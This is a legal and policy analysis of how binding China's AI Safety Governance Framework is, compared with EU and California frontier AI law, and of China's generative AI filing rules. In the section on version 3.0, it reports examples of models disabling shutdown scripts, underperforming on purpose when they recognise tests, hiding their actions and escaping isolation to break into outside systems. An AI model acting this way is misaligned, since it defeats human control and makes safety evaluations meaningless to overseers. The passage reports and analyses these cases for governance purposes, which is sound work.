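# The legal force of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, compared with EU and California law on frontier AI

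## What makes a rule binding in China, the EU and California

The AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework) is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and what developers, operators and users should do about them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) issues it. TC260 drafts standards and guidance under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online services and generative AI. It published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared the latest version with research institutes and companies, under CAC guidance.

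China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by the committee TC260, calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times. European and Californian lawmakers have similar concerns. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning mass casualties or very large damage from a single incident involving such a model.

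The AI Act and SB 53 are binding, which means that a company that neglects its duties under them breaks the law and can face legal consequences. The Framework is soft guidance, an official text that carries no such consequences, and ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. But Chinese officials have several ways of turning soft guidance into obligation, a process called hardening here, and a document's label is not a reliable sign of how far it has hardened.

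### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators settled on training compute, which a company can count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and engineers estimate it with a simple multiplication.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

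Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

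Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts and more compute has usually meant more capability. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs of that size. But compute is only a proxy for capability, since better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. In the Framework, TC260 instead grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

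### The ranks of Chinese norms

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of rank for Chinese legislation. A separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), governs standards. A third, the Administrative Penalty Law, sets limits on penalties. Together, the three statutes give roughly this picture.

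| Type of text | Who issues it | Example | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Any penalty the law provides, including criminal ones |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the central government) | Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace | Administrative penalties short of detention |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Warnings, public criticism, limited fines |
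| Normative document | An administrative body within its powers | Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | No penalty of its own |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or an authority it empowers | GB 45438-2025, on methods of labelling | A ban on the product or service, and liability under other statutes |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standardisation authority | GB/T 43697-2024, on classifying and grading data | Nothing by itself |
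| Committee technical document | A technical committee or its secretariat | TC260's practice guides | Nothing by itself |

In the upper rows, laws outrank administrative regulations, which outrank departmental rules, and only a law can create a crime. Article 91 of the Legislation Law matters most for AI because it bars a ministry from adding to anyone's obligations by departmental rule unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds to do so. The CAC therefore needs such grounds before it can copy the Framework into a rule and fine companies for breaking it.

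The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice to all ministries and provinces, defines normative documents as public documents that affect rights and duties, have general binding force and apply repeatedly over a period. But it prohibits officials from using them to create licences or penalties, or to add duties unlawfully. In practice, a normative document can spell out a duty that has its legal basis in another text, and the penalty has to come from that text.

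The title of a Chinese legal document is only a partial guide to its legal force. The State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), which sets the procedure for making administrative regulations, bars ministries from calling their rules *tiaoli* ("regulations"). But the State Council may call its own regulations *banfa* ("measures"), and the departmental rule and the normative document in the table also have that word in their titles. A reader who sees "measures" therefore has to check who issued them and by what procedure.

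Standards fall outside the hierarchy because the Legislation Law does not list them among the forms of legislation. The table places them below normative documents for convenience, but a mandatory standard can affect a company more than a normative document does. Under Article 25 of the Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Article 10 reserves such standards for matters like health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Catastrophic AI risk would seem to qualify, so if there is no mandatory standard on, say, loss of control, that would be because officials chose not to issue one.

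The state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards. Below these rank documents such as TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI. Its preface describes the series as standards-related technical documents that the committee's secretariat issues to publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The Framework has a similar status. *China*, an overview of version 1.0 by Zhang, a lawyer at the firm Fieldfisher, classed it as neither a law or regulation nor a national standard, but said legislators would probably consider it when drafting an AI law.

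The lower ranks are less separate than they look, because the people who write guidance at TC260 can also write the later standard on the same subject. Under Article 16 of the Standardization Law, technical committees draft recommended standards, and ministries may also entrust them with drafting mandatory ones. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, expected standards to follow version 2.0 in this way. It noted that TC260 was already inviting experts to help with a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

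### How a recommended standard comes to bind

Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of standards. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, argue that even a mandatory standard is only a set of technical requirements, and that its force comes from the statute that orders people to follow it. Sun (2024), in *技术标准的法治逻辑与实现路径*, would class technical standards as a kind of legal norm. The dispute matters less to a developer than it seems, because Sun also argues that standards get their substantive force from being cited in law. On either view, one has to look outside the standard, in four places, to see whether it binds.

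Citation in a rule is the most powerful way to make a standard binding. In *法规引用标准的理论阐释、运行机制与制度展望*, Li and Cui (2026), both of the China National Institute of Standardization, sort citations by their wording. If a rule-maker writes that companies "shall" or "must" follow a standard, complying with it becomes the only lawful way to perform the duty. If the wording is "may" or "refer to", the standard stays advisory.

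Small differences in how a law cites a standard can change what the law requires. The Electricity Law requires grid-connected operation to meet national or power industry standards, which makes the industry standards compulsory there even though industry standards are by definition only recommended. Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law requires compliance only with the *mandatory* requirements of national standards, which excludes GB/T standards. If a rule cites a standard by year, later editions have no effect until officials amend the rule. Without a year, the newest edition applies automatically, so a standards committee can change a legal duty without anyone amending the rule.

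**Contract.** A customer can write any standard into a purchase agreement, and a supplier who falls short is then in breach. In China, a recommended national standard (GB/T) can also apply to a contract that never mentions it. Under Article 511 of the Civil Code, if a contract is unclear about quality and the parties cannot settle the point, the mandatory national standard applies, or the recommended one if no mandatory standard exists.

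**A company's own declaration.** Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to announce which standards they implement, including recommended ones, and their products and services must then meet the requirements they announced. A company that does not meet them bears civil liability under Article 36. The further consequences in Article 37, such as an entry in the company's credit record, apply only to mandatory standards. The Framework is not a standard, so a company cannot declare it under Article 27, but a company could write the Framework's measures into its own enterprise standard and announce that.

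**A regulator's practice** can make a standard binding even when no written rule requires companies to follow it. A statute sets a general duty, a committee later issues a standard to support it, and officials begin to treat the standard as the test of whether a company has done its duty. Li and Cui describe this happening in Chinese administration even where no rule cites the standard. Sun likewise finds that officials rely on technical standards in large numbers of enforcement actions and that courts cite and review them in judgments. Tang and Wu (2026), in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, defend a limited form of this practice. Using the recommended standard on data grading as their case, they argue that its definitions and methods can fill gaps in laws on new technology, provided that the gaps need filling.

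The same could happen with a text that is not a standard. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed version 3.0 in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that the Framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it, so companies had better meet it beforehand. This is one academic's expectation, not a record of enforcement, but it fits the pattern that Li and Cui describe.

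Li and Cui warn that linking a recommended standard to legal liability can in effect make it compulsory, beyond what the legislature authorised. They find that China lacks proper review and remedies for such cases. A company might have a good argument that a regulator has demanded too much, but it may not want to risk making that argument to the agency that approves its products.

### The European and Californian equivalents

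An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, and national parliaments do not need to pass it again. Two kinds of text rank below it and have weaker legal force.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, the law presumes that they meet the requirements it covers. In Li and Cui's example, a toy built to the harmonised standard is presumed safe in the respects the standard covers, while a manufacturer that uses another method has to show that its toy is just as safe. Li and Cui found no Chinese rule that cites a standard in this way, as one of several sufficient ways to comply. If they are right, a Chinese company that follows a recommended standard gains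 goodwill and perhaps an easier inspection, but no legal presumption of compliance.

A code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it carries no presumption of conformity. The drafting process is also more open. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission's AI Office, describes independent chairs, an opening consultation with 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft with another 354. A company that refuses to sign breaks no rule, but it has the same duties under the Act and must prove in some other way that it meets them. China's Framework has no comparable duty behind it, so it would be misleading to treat it and the EU code as equivalent because both are "voluntary".

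In California, a statute such as SB 53 creates specific duties and names the official who may sue over them. Older and much broader law can also apply. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices in any industry, so a company that publishes a safety policy and disregards it may face a claim for misleading the public. Public nuisance law lets officials sue over conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Neither sets a compute threshold or mentions frontier models. Their breadth makes it harder for a developer to know in advance what they require than with a specific statute, because a court decides after the event what was unfair or unreasonable.

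Companies can use one document to address several regimes. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote a template safety framework that draws on the EU code and SB 53 and adds good practices found in neither.

### Four questions for each case

Rank alone, then, does not settle what a developer has to do. Four questions get closer.

1. **What legal form does the text have?** For Chinese texts this includes whether a higher-ranking rule cites it, and in what words.
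2. **Who owes the duty?** The AI Act and SB 53 single out developers of models above a threshold. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house may owe nothing under them.
3. **What follows from a breach?** The answer may be a fine, a ban, damages to a customer or nothing. It may also be the refusal of an approval, which can keep a product off the market without any finding that the company did wrong.
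4. **Has anyone used that consequence?** A rule's bite is how far it changes what developers do, whatever its legal form. A penalty that no authority has ever imposed may still frighten companies into compliance, but that needs evidence from their conduct, and the text of the law cannot supply it.

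## The AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

Each version of the Framework has come out during National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, which the CAC runs every September. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The text has become much more detailed, but its legal form has not changed.

### Authors and stated purposes

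TC260's name is on all three versions, though it did not organise all of the drafting. It led the work on version 1.0 and gathered comments from across the AI field, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which also answers to the CAC, organised version 2.0. That version's acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 organised version 3.0, and Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the contributors.

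Some of the companies that the Framework is meant to guide helped to write it. Their involvement gives them early notice of what officials are thinking about, and it probably makes the measures more practical to carry out. It may also make the text milder than one regulators would have written alone, although nobody outside the drafting group can easily check this.

English-language descriptions often make the Framework sound as if it has more legal force than it does. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin (2025) credits "the Chinese government" with drafting version 2.0. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.0 as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. Both descriptions are defensible, since the committee works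 under a government agency and did issue the text. But a reader who knew the Framework only from one of them would probably think it was a regulation.

TC260 has described the Framework's purpose as building consensus, never as regulation. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which reproduces the English text, the committee wrote the first version to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others. The Initiative is a set of proposals for international cooperation that China put forward in October 2023. CNCERT-CC said version 2.0 would deepen consensus on AI safety, ethics and governance. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says it hopes to build "practical consensus" (实践共识) on preventing and governing AI risks. The emphasis has shifted from diplomacy to practice, but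 joining a consensus is still voluntary.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting organised by | TC260 | CNCERT-CC | TC260 |
| Stated purpose | Implement the Global AI Governance Initiative | Keep up with the technology and deepen consensus | Build consensus on practice |
| Guidelines arranged by | Type of actor | Stage of work | Stage of work |
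| Main additions | | Risk grading, open-source models, a principle on loss of control | AI agents, robots, models that deceive evaluators or break into outside systems |

### How the text works

Version 3.0 has five chapters and three annexes, in Chinese and English. The chapters cover principles, classes of risk, technical measures, governance measures and guidelines for people who work with AI. The earlier versions have roughly the same structure.

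The drafters divide risks into three classes by source. *Inherent* risks are defects in the technology itself, such as models that generate made-up facts, tampered training data or faulty chips. *Application* risks arise when people use or misuse a system. *Derivative* risks are wider effects on society, including lost jobs, environmental damage and, at the extreme, AI that escapes human control. The chapter on technical measures follows the same classes, so readers can look up a suggested response to a risk. Sheehan and Singer regard this pairing of risks and responses as the core of the document.

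The responses to risks in version 2.0 vary a good deal in quality. One risk is that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from a model. The drafters suggest keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. A developer can do this, but it would not be enough by itself, because the drafters also worry about systems that retrieve documents while answering a question, which can find material that was not in their training data. For loss of control, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for use in extreme situations. For flaws that spread from an open-source model into products built on it, they say only that assessment "should be strengthened", and it is hard to see how a company could tell whether it had followed that advice. Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open-source models unsatisfying.

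The governance chapter is addressed mostly to the state. In version 3.0 it covers the overall design of AI governance, the capacity to carry it out, day-to-day safety management, international consensus and regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. TC260 also lists risks that no developer could remove, such as the risk that "certain countries" may use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This complaint about foreign policy appears in the same chapter as data poisoning and hallucination. A regulator who wanted to turn the Framework into rules for companies would first have to pick out the parts that companies can act on.

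### What version 2.0 changed

The gravest risks were already in version 1.0, though version 2.0 is often credited with introducing them. Geopolitechs' summary of the 2024 text includes help for malicious actors who seek knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. Version 2.0, from 2025, explains these dangers at greater length and attaches measures to them. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, said that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. That seems right only in the sense that version 2.0 made these risks more prominent.

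Sources also disagree about when the framework first covered derivative risks. Geopolitechs finds all three classes of risk in version 1.0, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in a television interview on version 3.0 reprinted by 华侨网, dates the attention to derivative risks to version 2.0. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, because version 1.0 (2024) mentioned effects on employment and social order but placed them under the uses of AI, and version 2.0 (2025) put them in a separate class.

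Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that version 2.0 also introduced the principle on preventing loss of control. An annex on trustworthy AI supports this principle. The annex begins with human control and advises developers to set up a control system at critical stages so that people make the final decision.

The framework contains the first authoritative discussion of open-source models as a source of risk in a Chinese government document, according to Sheehan and Singer. Anyone can download and modify the weights (the trained parameters) of these models, and Chinese companies had released many of them by 2025, with official support. The drafters worried that a defect in a popular base model would pass into everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Version 3.0 treats open and closed models more even-handedly. In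 it, TC260 writes that a closed model's safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, while users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot repair every copy.

Risk grading was the change with the most legal potential. Version 1.0 sorted risks by type but had no method for ranking them. The 2025 version proposed grading each risk by the nature of the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and it asked sector regulators to adapt the method. For example, a small office might use a model to draft letters while an electricity company uses the same model to help control a regional grid. The level of intelligence is the same in both cases, but the second use deserves a higher grade because a mistake could cut off power to millions of people.

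This method is awkward for regulating developers, because a developer knows in advance whether its training compute will cross the EU or Californian threshold but cannot know a grade that depends on how customers later use the model. It is better suited to regulating hospitals or power stations.

Version 2.0 also made the guidelines more detailed. In version 1.0, TC260 gave general advice to developers, service providers and users. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures, which Geopolitechs describes as covering research and development, deployment, operation and use. During development, for example, a company should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and before deployment it should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison fairly describes the difference in detail,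 but the added detail does not make version 2.0 more binding.

### What version 3.0 added

By September 2026, TC260 had given AI agents their own section in the risk chapter and a separate annex on managing their risks. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. The annex fills about nine pages of the 48-page Chinese text, roughly as many as all the guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users together. "Embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also has its own section. Wen considers this the main structural change, because an agent's actions online can now have physical effects.

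The section on agents breaks the risk down by the parts of the system:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals the agent's credentials, or it has more access than its task requires.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands an instruction or drifts from its goal.
- Tools: it calls a plug-in that an attacker has altered.
- Memory: false information that it stored earlier corrupts a later decision, or an attacker steals what it has stored.

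Most of this is ordinary security engineering. The passage on model behaviour is more unusual. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives three examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in their environment, escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems.

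TC260 names no company or model there, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the drafters were evidently following current incidents. They sensibly concluded from the examples that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests measure what they are supposed to. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a good result is weak evidence about how it will behave in use. This is a problem for every regime that relies on evaluations, including the binding ones.

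The preface to version 3.0 goes further and describes AI as showing a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It says that whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control merits attention and vigilance. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column that argues for direct safety contacts between the United States and China, cites this passage as evidence that Beijing takes the risk seriously. The passage does show that the concern has reached an official text. But attention and vigilance are very modest responses to a risk of that size, and the preface does not say who should be vigilant or what they should do if the trend continues.

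### What the wording asks of developers

In the English text that SESEC reproduces, the developer guidelines in version 1.0 list what developers "should" do. For example, developers should test their models regularly and write detailed test reports with plans for improvement. TC260 did not say who should receive those reports or by when, so a company could follow the guideline without showing its report to anyone. TC260 also set no compute threshold above which the guidelines apply and no penalty for ignoring them.

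The "should" in the guidelines translates *ying* (应), which is a stronger word. Under GB/T 1.1, the national standard on how to write standards, *ying* marks a requirement, like the English "shall", and *yi* (宜) marks a recommendation. A Chinese engineer could therefore reasonably read the guidelines as a list of requirements. But *ying* only indicates what a company must do to follow the document. It does not oblige the company to follow it, just as a recommended standard remains recommended even if it uses "shall" throughout.

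Translation causes other difficulties. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so it can cover a rogue model, a stolen password and a politically sensitive answer. The official English version of the third Framework also translates another Chinese term in two ways, as "secondary" risks in one chapter heading and "derivative" risks in another. Arguments about the exact scope of a provision should be based on the Chinese text.

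Many sentences in the principles of version 3.0 have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy documents but makes it hard to tell who has which duties. The verbs are "encourage", "promote", "strengthen", "ensure" and, in the third principle, "clarify" (明确), which TC260 applies to the safety responsibilities of model developers, service providers and system users. In the general statement before the principles, TC260 also writes of "pressing home" (压实) the responsibilities of the parties concerned, a phrase familiar from Party and government documents.

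The sentence on "clarifying responsibilities" is difficult to read as creating a duty. A duty needs at least a person who owes it and an act that the person must perform, and the sentence mentions developers without saying what they are responsible for. It therefore reads as a task for whoever writes the later rules. The Chinese noun *zeren* (责任) adds to the uncertainty, since it can mean a moral responsibility, a job or legal liability. Even if TC260 had written out a precise duty, it could not have imposed it, since even a ministry needs grounds in higher law to do that.

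Officials have since filled in some of the content. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report that China National Radio republished, sets out the Framework's division of labour fairly clearly. Government departments are to improve rules and standards and to monitor risks. Companies are to build safety requirements into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. This is more definite than "clarifying", but each company still decides which requirements to build in.

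The Framework comes closest to a command in its passage on open-source models. According to the interviewer who spoke to Wen, version 3.0 sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using such models and draws "red lines". In a document of this rank, a prohibition can have legal consequences only where another law already forbids the act, or where a contract or regulator adopts the list.

### The four questions

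The Framework is legally a technical document of a standards committee, as the CAC describes it in its notice on version 2.0 (translated by Geopolitechs). A higher-ranking rule could make the Framework binding by citing it, but the experts who have explained it do not point to one. When the television interviewer asked Wen how companies could be brought to act on a text that is not compulsory, Wen spoke of regulators' expectations and users' trust, and named no rule that requires compliance.

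The Framework covers more people and organisations than any of the binding laws. Its guidelines for research and development apply even to a laboratory that keeps its model in-house, though China's 2023 measures on generative AI may not cover such a laboratory. The Framework also covers a start-up with a small model, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and an ordinary user. It places no legal duty on any of them. The Framework also arranges its guidelines by stage, which makes it less clear who should act when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs the service.

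Breaching the Framework has no direct consequence. A company that ignores it may lose some trust among customers who care about it, which Wen mentions as a reason to comply. If the company has promised a customer in a contract to follow the Framework, that customer can sue under the contract, not the Framework.

The Framework has no penalty to enforce, so the most interesting evidence of its legal force would be a regulator relying on it when applying another law. Neither Wen nor Sheehan and Singer cite such a case.

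### Guidance or advance notice

As a matter of law, the Framework is only guidance. DataGuidance's *China: TC260 releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a notice from a legal information service, presents version 1.0 as a text to guide safe development and use. Sheehan and Singer say that version 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document, and they compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

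But Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does. Their main evidence is how soon work on standards followed each version. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. TC260 called for help with the standard on risk grading ten days after it published version 2.0. On this view, each version gives developers advance notice of what officials may require next.

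The argument partly depends on who the Framework is for. If it is mainly a diplomatic document, it is a poor guide to future Chinese rules. Some evidence supports that reading, including the Framework's link to the Global AI Governance Initiative, its official English translations and its calls for countries to share information about threats. China Daily quoted an expert named Hong who presented version 2.0 as a way of aligning with international norms. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. They point out that officials launched version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event when they could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Geopolitechs likewise expects the CAC to concentrate on the domestic system and leave diplomacy to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted.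 Version 3.0 recommends that organisation as a platform for cooperation, but TC260 launched it at the same domestic event as version 2.0, so the 2025 argument for a domestic audience still seems to hold.

Labelling is a weak example because it concerns online content, and Sheehan and Singer themselves observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. A standard on labels was therefore likely in any case. The passages on weapons or loss of control may become binding more slowly, or not at all. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and officials will not give all of them equal priority. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks. Version 3.0 supports this judgment, since it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

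There are some signs that the graver risks are moving in the same direction. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* reported that plans for technical standards included frontier risks as early as the first months of 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American developer Anthropic had warned about. In version 3.0's principle on loss of control, TC260 asks for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so it evidently did not think the document was enough on its own. Plans and requests are weaker evidence than a finished standard, but they are what we would expect to see first if hardening were under way.

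Wen's remark about regulators is the most direct support for the advance-notice reading, but the several outlets that repeated it all draw on one television interview. In the Chinese text, which the news site 杭州网 also carried, Wen says that regulators *can* use the Framework as a ruler to measure companies. The English version in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says that regulators "may follow this guideline". The Chinese wording is more useful to a company because it suggests that an official might ask how far the company's practice falls short of the Framework.

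To measure companies in this way, regulators would need tests, and officials admit that many of these are missing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies was more confident, and described an evaluation system that combines companies' self-assessment, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Both officials work for organisations that helped to draft version 3.0. Li's spot checks would put considerable pressure on companies to follow the Framework if officials used its guidelines as the standard, but Li did not say what legal power officials would use or what would happen to a company that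 did badly.

Industry may write some of the missing tests. Tang Ning, a director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told the same programme that trade bodies could bring users and security firms together to draft association standards, which might later become industry or national ones. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to rely heavily on standards and evaluations, because officials can revise them quickly and developers can help write them. They add that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks in 2025.

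Earlier, in February 2024, TC260 issued basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Like the Framework, they were a technical document without mandatory force. Jia Kai, a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that their effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors understood and applied them. The requirements had an advantage over the Framework because the 2023 measures already obliged some providers to carry out a safety assessment, and the authorities needed a way to judge the results.

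## Filing a generative AI service before launch

In China, a company must file a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a binding departmental rule that the CAC and six other central government departments issued in July 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but it roughly means services that can influence what people think or bring them together to act.

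A provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm under older rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 17 does not specify what the assessment should contain, what result is good enough or whether the provider must finish before launch. The CAC has since built a separate filing procedure for generative AI services, which it bases on the Measures. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, treats this procedure as distinct from algorithm filing and as a step companies complete before their product goes online.

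In practice, filing is closer to a licensing procedure, because the CAC decides which filings are complete and acts against services that skip it. The Chinese term, *bei'an* (备案), suggests that a company only has to notify the regulator.

### How a technical document became the test

In February 2024, TC260 supplied the missing test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a non-binding technical document numbered TC260-003. The document directs companies that file a service to assess it by the method in chapter 9 and submit the report. SESEC therefore describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17.

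The Measures are older than TC260-003 and do not cite it, but the document gained force through the CAC's practice. A company that ignored the method in TC260-003 would not break any rule, but it would have to convince the CAC that it had assessed its service properly in some other way. Its product would stay off the market until then.

Under TC260-003, if a company's own measure departs from the text but achieves the same effect, the company may explain the measure and submit proof that it works.

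In April 2025 the requirements became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It is based on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Like every GB/T standard, it is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. Its drafters included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so some of the companies assessed against the standard helped to write it.

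GB/T 45654 keeps most of the numbers in TC260-003 but changes some of the rules around them. Under TC260-003, a company that built on another firm's foundation model had to choose one that was already on file and to assess the supply chain for its chips and software. GB/T 45654 contains neither rule. It adds requirements for models that run on a phone or other device, such as a keyword filter on the device itself. TC260-003 also required providers to act against users, for example by suspending them, after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. GB/T 45654 lets each provider choose the number.

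The method's formal rank made little difference to the companies, which were already using it when it was only a committee document. The CAC could have kept using it in that form. The national standard widened the scope and added a more detailed procedure for checking each requirement. The standard's translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it unclear how enforceable its stricter measures would be in such a competitive industry.

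### A filing step by step

A provider that trained its own model needs to file with the national CAC. If its app only calls a model that is already on file, it needs a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. According to 朱 and 吕, a company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name will usually need a filing as well.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, requires a new filing. The lawyers think writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a document database does not normally require one, but substantial retraining may. No public rule defines "substantial". The lawyers suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things and who controls it.

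The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, directs providers to their local office for both procedures. For a filing, the company describes where the model came from, what data it learned from, what it can do and how the company controls its output. The main document is the safety assessment report. For each provision, TC260-003 requires a finding of "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the legal review must sign the report.

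Most of the work is in the testing behind the report. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must drop a source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy" (违法不良). This is a term from Chinese internet regulation that covers subversion, pornography, discrimination, infringements of other people's rights and much else. Next, the company compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and updates it every week. It also writes three banks of test questions, which it updates every month:

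- at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a harmful answer
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer

The company then draws random samples and calculates the results. GB/T 45654 sets the following minimums.

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
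| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
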